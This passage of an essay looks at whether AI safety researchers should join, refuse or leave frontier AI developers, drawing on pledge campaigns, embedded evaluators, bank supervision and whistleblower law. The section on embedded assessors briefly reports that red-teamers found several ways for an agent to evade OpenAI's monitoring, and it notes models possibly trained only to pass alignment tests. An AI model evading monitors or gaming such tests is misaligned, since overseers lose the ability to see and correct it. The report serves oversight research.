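Staff at government and industrial laboratories could not easily sign the pledge, because many had no say over who funded their work and refusing might have meant resigning. Instead, they wrote to Congress asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. By June 1986, more than 1,600 people had signed, including many who worked on the programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun* (1986). A Senate aide told Nadis that Congress got a sense that "all is not well" from hearing both from scientists who refused the work and from worried scientists who were doing it. Coxon and Evan Hubinger had a similar combined effect in 2026, when one had left Anthropic and the other had stayed.

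The pledge probably contributed to the slower growth, mainly by making SDI look less respectable, but nobody can say by how much. It did not end the programme. According to *Time*, Congress approved $20.2 billion for it over seven years before the House cut a later request by almost $2 billion. The shield was never built, and *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, says Reagan's vision became a greatly enlarged research programme rather than a working weapon.

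Nadis thought an earlier refusal in West Germany had been more successful. In the *Göttingen Declaration* (1957), by Bopp, Born and colleagues, 18 leading scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, said they would take no part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. Nadis overstated its effect in writing that it "completely killed" a government bomb project, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make such weapons. In 1958 its parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, which would stay under US control. The scientists' refusal to work on a German bomb could not stop the government from relying on American ones.

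A similar pledge by AI researchers could deprive frontier developers of more labour than the physicists took from SDI, because these companies depend on a small number of specialists. It would also change the replaceability calculation, which depends on the next candidate accepting the job. Ellen gives a different reason for collective refusal, arguing that if career advisers and safety groups stopped recommending these jobs, the public would learn that people worried about AI do not condone the race. Ellen would rather see less talented and "sketchy-looking" people in these jobs. That could reduce the companies' undue legitimacy, but it would also put less careful people in charge of the safeguards.

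A boycott might have less political effect now than it did in the 1980s. Congress funded the Strategic Defense Initiative each year, so legislators who doubted the program could cut its budget directly. Frontier developers raise money from investors and customers, so a boycott that embarrassed them in Washington would slow them only if it led to regulation or frightened those investors or customers.

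Organisers would also have to keep a refusal campaign going. Weissman told Nadis that people burned out and replacements were hard to find, especially once the campaign seemed to have succeeded. Its example did spread to other fields. More than 200 biologists and chemists signed a pledge against research for biological and chemical weapons within a few months of its launch in 1987.

### Refusals nobody hears about

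Most people who decline a job do so privately, so the public record contains many more resignations than refusals. That difference is almost no evidence about whether resigning or refusing does more good.

Suppose 200 candidates a year refuse jobs at frontier developers over safety concerns, and five say so publicly. Those five are probably better known than the rest, or more eager to campaign, so their effect is a poor guide to what an ordinary refusal achieves. The other 195 might have more influence in total, by leaving posts empty for longer or forcing companies to raise pay, but outsiders wouldn't connect those effects with their refusals. Well-known resignations are also unrepresentative, though outsiders can often find the quieter ones by checking who has left.

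A fair comparison would match people who resigned publicly with people of similar standing who publicly refused similar posts, but too few refusals are known to do this. Refusing has the advantage of being easier to reverse. A candidate who says no this year may get another offer next year, while few companies would rehire someone who had publicly accused them of recklessness.

Frontier developers could supply much of the missing evidence. They know how many offers candidates decline and how long posts stay empty, and recruiters commonly ask people why they said no. No developer is known to publish these figures.

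## What can outsiders achieve without joining?

Someone who turns down a post at a frontier developer can spend the same years on lawsuits, legislation or outside testing, so joining is worthwhile only if it does more good than that work would. Outsiders have achieved a fair amount. In 2025 they stopped OpenAI from leaving its nonprofit's control, which is partly why Paul Christiano can vote on whether the company releases a model.

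### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares instead and become a rich charity working in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had expected and investors wanted ordinary equity.

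Opponents of OpenAI's plan turned to the courts and to state attorneys general. Elon Musk had already sued, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the plan before a trial. A coalition of California charities asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April, 12 former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Musk's case, saying that OpenAI had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit staff. The same month, the campaign group Not For Private Gain published an open letter in which legal scholars, former staff and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan.

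On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

The two officials probably mattered most, because they could go to court to protect a charity's assets, while most of the campaigners could only ask them to. A lawsuit might have cost OpenAI a great deal even if it eventually won, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by $10 billion or more if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year.

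OpenAI still got most of what its investors wanted. Under the old structure, the first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. The new company has ordinary shares, with no limit on returns. The nonprofit has a stake and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If AI becomes as valuable as OpenAI's leaders have predicted, the public will have given up a very large claim on the company's profits in exchange for continued nonprofit control and the attorneys general's conditions on safety.

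It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused. In December 2024, before most of the letters arrived, Jennings told the court in Musk's case that she was reviewing the plan, and she might have objected without the letters. The letters gave both officials legal arguments and evidence that they would have public support. Outsiders had to sign them because serving OpenAI directors and employees were not free to do so.

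During its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. A small charity may have to spend months of its budget on lawyers to answer a subpoena. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

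### A California law without audits

Outsiders also helped pass California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its sponsors included the youth-led group Encode and the Secure AI Project. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. He then asked a group of experts for advice, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee. SB 53 drew on the group's report.

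The law makes large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. They may not punish staff who report a catastrophic danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

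An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits every year from 2030. Lawmakers dropped that requirement in September 2025, and TechCrunch noted at the time that technology companies had fought such audits in other bills as too burdensome. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month. The final law requires a company to describe its precautions but gives no outsider the right to inspect them, so any outside inspection depends on what the company is willing to offer.

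### Assessors inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone cannot measure.

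In September 2026, as industry leaders called for a slowdown, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four more on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it may examine | Particular limits |
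|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with roughly the access of its own risk assessment staff | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run: saved versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records | First phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Restricted contact with staff; OpenAI must attest to what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
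| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, using a handful of models | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the best terms at Anthropic. Its team has company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of these categories, according to *Anthropic Gives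 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom to look around. They can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A six-person team from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. She said employees "tell you what you're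 missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than assessment and concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The dismissed researchers Korbak and colleagues had urged OpenAI in October to keep that promise.

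Both companies' terms are nonetheless looser than they used to be. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto METR's review of that part of its August risk report, though it made no redactions. A year before the pilots, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) published contract terms that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Assessors have considerably more influence when they can publish unwelcome conclusions without asking permission.

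Payment is a smaller problem than one might expect. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI offered to pay all outside testers, but some refused the money.

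### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

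The distinction matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

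An outsider without access could not have made the August correction, and an employee who made it in public might have lost their job. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, but it could not show readers most of the reasons for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

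This is a bigger drawback in AI than in accounting, where auditors apply settled rules and other accountants can predict roughly what they will find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests. If experts can't yet agree on how to judge the evidence, a trusted assessor's verdict is a poor substitute for publishing it. But publishing everything could help a reckless rival, so Cotra's remedy carries a safety risk as well as a commercial one.

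There is better evidence of a practical effect at OpenAI. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to evade the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and METR published the results on 22 October. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Hugging Face attack gave it a strong reason to do that anyway, but the two outsiders had at least pointed out where its monitoring was weak.

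### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks for US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. These examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, the bank cannot send them away, and their agencies can fine it or restrict its business. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has none of these rights or powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees are also based.

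METR needs Anthropic's cooperation but not its money, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR examined four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and acknowledges in the report that wanting to stay on good terms with them influenced how it ran the exercise and some of its redaction decisions.

Examiners with legal powers can grow deferential too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who hesitated to challenge bankers and quoted one who said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, said the New York Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on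 conflicts of interest. It denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

Such accounts can't show how common the problem is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) measured leniency by comparing federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed in states where the gap was larger. A bank's rating therefore depended partly on which regulator inspected it, though the study does not show that individual examiners become more lenient the longer they stay.

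Keeping examiners further away also has risks. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found that after a federal bank regulator closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than nearby banks whose supervisors' office had stayed open. Examiners seem to learn things nearby that they miss from a distance, which supports the case for putting assessors inside AI companies.

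Rotating examiners is the usual way to keep them from growing too familiar with the firms they supervise, but it also loses knowledge of those firms. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that New York Fed staff had noticed risks in that office years earlier but never carried out the examinations they had planned. One reason was a 2011 reorganisation that replaced much of the team with people who knew too little about the office. There is little direct evidence that rotating individual examiners makes them stricter.

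For now, short stays are probably a bigger risk for AI assessors than long ones. The OpenAI pilots whose length is public last between six weeks and four months, which is hardly enough time to learn how a company of thousands works, let alone become too sympathetic to it. The American banking study suggests a different precaution, having two assessors judge the same thing and comparing their answers. OpenAI has four assessors but gave each a different question, so a lenient one would be hard to spot.

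Who selects and pays the inspector may matter more than how long they stay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants there. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show which mattered most. AI companies still choose their own assessors. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. A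 central fund with random assignment would be worth including.

### How uncompromising campaigners can help moderates

Many campaigners, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, regard all of this as far too timid. Their demands could still help the people they denounce. In what sociologists call the radical flank effect, the presence of more radical campaigners changes how the public, funders or officials treat the moderates in the same movement. The effect can be positive, if moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if people blame the whole movement for what the radicals do. Herbert Haines introduced the term in the 1980s, after finding that donations to moderate American civil rights groups had grown as Black radicalism became more prominent.

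The effect also appeared in British survey data from a real protest. In November 2022 supporters of Just Stop Oil, which opposes new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the motorway around London and stopped traffic over several days. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, used surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older, more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

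The increase of 2.6 percentage points is small, and other news could have contributed to it, because the survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protest. The survey also measured sympathy for an organisation, and gaining sympathy is a much smaller achievement than changing the law.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) gives firmer evidence about the cause, from two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, even though the description of the moderates stayed the same. Radical tactics, such as damaging property, produced this effect, but radical demands alone did not. Campaigners who ask for a complete halt to AI development but hold lawful rallies may therefore do little for the moderates. Those who broke the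 law might do more, but they would risk hurting people and discrediting everyone who shares their fears, and a small gain in sympathy would not be worth that.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect on AI policy, where the audience that matters is a few hundred managers and legislators rather than the public. A simpler reason to think that insiders and outsiders need each other is that a director who proposes a delay has a better chance if managers expect legislators to impose something worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance a company accepts a six-week delay is 5% with no pressure, 10% if only a director argues for it, 15% if only campaigners do, and 40% if both do. The director then adds 5 points without a campaign and 25 with one. If real pressures combine in this way, a person's leverage inside a company depends on how many capable people have stayed outside.

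Outsiders also benefit from insiders. The 2025 campaign relied on former employees who could describe what OpenAI had promised them, and assessors depend on current staff to tell them where to look. Transluce must leave unreleased models out of its public report, but it will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Its researchers will have no vote on the committee, but they will supply evidence to Christiano and the other members, who do vote and have no known staff to gather it for them.

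## On what terms is a role worth accepting?

The same person can have good reason to accept one post at a frontier developer and refuse another, and the wording of a contract can change the answer. A rough calculation helps to show which terms matter most:

value of joining = (chance that an important decision arises × improvement in the chance of a safe outcome × stakes) + value of what the person learns − legitimacy cost − outside work given up

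The improvement from taking the role is the person's chance of changing the decision minus the chance that whoever would otherwise take the post would change it. The harm from lending the developer legitimacy likewise includes only the reassurance that this person's name would give beyond what the substitute's would. Someone whose work would also make models more capable has to subtract the harm from that too.

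Suppose a frontier developer offers an experienced alignment researcher three two-year roles: a part-time trusteeship, an unpaid advisory board seat and a full-time research job. The figures below are invented, and their unit is a year of work by a typical safety researcher outside frontier developers. A decision with stakes of 100 therefore matters as much as 100 such years.

| | Trusteeship | Advisory post | Research job |
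|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an important decision arises | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Person's chance of changing it | 15% | 2% | 30% |
| Substitute's chance of changing it | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| Stakes | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Gain from better decisions | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Learning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Legitimacy cost | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Outside work given up | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| **Value of joining** | **+1.3** | **−0.3** | **+0.3** |
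| The answer changes if | the substitute's chance is above 12.6% | the legitimacy cost is below 0.5 | the outside work is worth more than 2.3 |

The case for accepting the trusteeship looks clear, but it depends entirely on the researcher's advantage of five percentage points over the substitute. If the substitute is nearly as good, the researcher should refuse. A candidate for a powerful seat should therefore try hard to find out who else the company is considering.

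An adviser seldom changes a decision, so whether the role is worth accepting depends on how much harm the adviser does by lending the company legitimacy. Permission to publish the board's advice might bring that harm below 0.5, because outsiders could then see when the company had ignored the advice.

In the research job, decisions such as whether to adopt a new safeguard are smaller but come up more often. The largest loss is two years of outside work, and a researcher who is more than 15% better than average at that work should turn the job down. Joe Carlsmith seems to have seen his own choice similarly. He wrote that if he left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be better work elsewhere rather than the ethics of building advanced AI.

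The stakes are the hardest figure to estimate, and the trusteeship is a bad offer if they are below 48. Candidates may also unknowingly choose figures that favour the option they want, so it would help to have someone with nothing to gain fill in the table, preferably before the company mentions pay.

### The option of leaving as a witness

Joining also gives a person the option to resign later and tell legislators or the public what they saw, a benefit the table omits. This option is worth something even if they never use it, but only if they really could use it.

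Suppose there is a 20% chance that the researcher will see something worth exposing, and exposing it would be worth 5 units. The option to expose it is worth at most 1 unit. To use that option, the researcher needs a contract that allows them to speak and enough money to leave, and must still want to speak after two years among colleagues who see things differently. If each of these conditions has an 80% chance of holding, all three hold about 51% of the time, and the option adds about 0.5 units to the value of the research job. If each has a 40% chance, it adds less than 0.1 units.

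A role can also be worth accepting because what someone learns from it can inform their later choices. Carlsmith wasn't sure that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough "to be worth getting more direct data on". He expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay. A trial like this is more useful to someone who is prepared to act on a bad result. Refusing a role also keeps options open, because a refusal is easier to reverse than a public resignation.

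### Access, votes and removal

Candidates have the most bargaining power before they accept, and access to evidence is probably the best thing to bargain for. A director of a Delaware corporation can inspect its records, but a trustee, observer or adviser has only the access that somebody has agreed to give them.

California law gives directors of the largest developers another source of information. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), which reproduces part of the state's AI safety law, SB 53, these companies must let staff report catastrophic risks anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. The section does not mention trustees or the directors of a parent nonprofit, so someone in such a role should ask for the same reports in writing.

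Outside auditors may soon give directors another source of information. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A board candidate could ask that these auditors report to the board's safety committee as well as to managers.

A vote is worth much less if managers choose what the body votes on. A candidate could ask for a list of decisions that must be put to a vote, such as starting the largest training runs or resuming a test after a serious incident. Advisers, who have no vote, could ask the company to answer their advice in writing. A promise can be useful even if the company breaks it, as Axon's promise to consult its ethics board was to the members who resigned.

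Most of these roles are also easy to end. Anthropic's trustees face re-election by their colleagues every year, and Google ended DeepMind's health panel by reorganising the business it reviewed. A fixed term, with removal only for listed reasons, would make a member harder to remove. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, and a new member could ask for a similar warning before the Foundation removes anyone from the committee.

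Allies can matter as much as formal powers. Suppose a five-member committee needs three votes to delay a model, and one member wants a delay. If each of the other four has an independent 30% chance of supporting it, the delay passes 35% of the time, or 66% if one of the four is certain to support it. A candidate should therefore talk to the existing members before accepting, and might accept only if the company appoints a second person who shares the candidate's concerns.

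### Speech, money and legal cover

Carlsmith settled what he could say publicly before he started at Anthropic. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes about his own work there, such as the model spec he helps write. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. He does not think he is obliged to defend Anthropic, or to object publicly whenever he disagrees with it.

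These are generous terms for an employee, but the approval rule covers the subject he will know best. If he came to think the spec was dangerous, he would need Anthropic's permission to publish his reasons. He might have done better with terms like METR's, which limit Anthropic to redacting certain categories of information.

A public disclaimer, like the one Paul Christiano published when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, is easier to obtain because it needs nobody's consent. It would reach more people if the company printed it in its own announcement. Christiano's disclaimer would also be more useful if it specified the "externally verifiable behavior and results" he had in mind. Without that, readers can't tell what OpenAI would have to do, or by when, for him to conclude that his board seat was ineffective.

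Candidates should read the exit papers before they start, since OpenAI's once allowed it to cancel equity that staff had already earned. Carlsmith writes that Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, but has discontinued them and no longer enforces them. He thinks a comment about them by co-founder Sam McCandlish was misleading, though McCandlish later clarified it. A contract can state that no such agreement exists and that the company will never make earned pay depend on signing one.

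Trustees at Anthropic hold no equity, and an employee can ask for more of their pay in cash. Carlsmith planned to live within his means, which makes it easier to resign but does not stop a shareholder from hoping the share price will rise. He recognised that some risk to his judgement would remain. Promising the shares to a charity in advance removes the personal gain, although the donor may still want the charity to receive more.

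Someone who objects to a powerful company may also need a lawyer. Delaware law lets corporations pay the legal costs of directors, officers, employees and agents who acted in good faith, but leaves much of this to the company's discretion. The contract should require the company to pay legal bills as they arrive, including those from lawsuits that begin after the person has left. Anyone in a dispute with the company itself will want a lawyer the company did not choose.

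### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the gravest AI risks do not yet involve breaking any law.

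A Senate bill would fill much of this gap by protecting current and former AI employees who disclose a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The bill went to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026 its two main sponsors proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. There is no sign that Congress had passed either measure by early December.

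California protects more people. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, explains that any employee may report a violation of law to the authorities, including a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework. But only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear whether this group includes most safety and security staff or just a small team.

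The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The cause must be a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI worries that people will keep quiet because they can't tell whether a new kind of risk meets this standard. New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

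SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover board members or contractors. Legislators removed contractors from an earlier version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Directors, trustees and outside advisers therefore have to obtain by contract some of the protection that the law gives employees.

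Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not expressly protect someone who goes to the press or posts on X, as Jacob Coxon did, even in an emergency. Nor does it list private evaluators, so Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not have counted as protected reports.

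If a company retaliates, the state can fine it no more than $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The employee's right to sue is more valuable. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees and grant a temporary order while the case continues.

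That shift in the burden of proof could decide a case in which both sides have a plausible story. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is hard to prove in such a case. But her concerns were about child safety and might not have met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

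The law also applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so. A candidate at any other developer should ask whether the company accepts that the law covers it. A similar law will apply in Illinois from 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Illinois law includes California's whistleblower protections.

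European law protects more kinds of people. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Some member states may be slow to apply it. The directive also covers board members, and it sometimes protects people who go public, such as when the danger is imminent. People can report to the EU's AI Office through an encrypted tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* states that the office will confirm receipt within seven working days and report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three months is a long wait if the report concerns a model the company is about to release. The directive may also not cover a danger that involves no breach of EU rules.

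### Leaving conditions

Many people tell themselves they will resign if things get bad enough. Carlsmith wrote that if he came to see the job as a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up" and leave. The intention is honest, but it doesn't specify an event that anyone else could check, and even a more precise promise can fail.

Important terms may stay undefined until it is too late. Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to define tests for its fourth level of risk before it trained models at the third. Critics say the company trained third-level models without defining these "warning sign evaluations". Carlsmith had not looked into the details, but he thought a company's ability to revise such policies, even through its own amendment procedure, showed the limits of relying on them. An individual can revise a private promise even more easily, because nobody else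 has to approve the change.

Numerical conditions are clearer, but people can disagree about whether the number has been reached. For example, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether AI had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, so an employee who had promised to quit when the speed doubled could have stayed without technically breaking the promise.

People also find it hard to abandon a decision they made themselves. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million in the next round, while those who had inherited the same choice gave it about $9 million. A researcher who has defended a controversial job to friends might react similarly to bad news about it.

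Under the decision model, staying appears more valuable as a company becomes more dangerous, because important decisions become more likely and the stakes rise. This gives a person who promised to leave in those circumstances a reason to stay. Sometimes that reasoning is right, as when a safety committee facing a reckless release needs its most careful member. A person may therefore be right to break a promise to leave that was based on danger alone.

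Conditions based on lost influence avoid this problem, because when they come true the case for staying has become weaker. A member of a safety committee could promise to resign, and say why, if the company:

- releases a model after the committee has voted to stop it;
- withholds an incident report for 30 days after the committee asks for it;
- reduces the committee's powers without its consent.

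Axon's board behaved roughly like this, since most of its members resigned only once the company had stopped consulting them.

Writing a condition down seems to help. In a 1955 experiment by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own judgement went along with the group much less often. Signing the paper and handing it in made little further difference, so the experiment supports making a record more than making it public. But the experiment lasted only minutes, and the participants' salaries didn't depend on their answers.

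Over longer periods, it may help if somebody else checks whether a promise is kept and there is a penalty for breaking it. In a 2010 study in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Smokers offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not. Only 11% opened one, which suggests that most people avoid binding themselves even to something they want to do.

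Someone joining a frontier developer could give a dated copy of their conditions to a friend outside the industry, with permission to publish it if one of the events it lists occurs. A joint promise with colleagues might be stronger. If five members of a safety team each agree to resign when at least three others do, nobody has to resign alone, and the company would find them harder to replace than one person. OpenAI's staff jointly threatened to resign in 2023, though their aim was to bring Sam Altman back. No safety team at a frontier developer is known to have made such an agreement in advance. Directors could agree on when they would resign, but not on how they would vote, since each has a legal duty to judge every decision independently.
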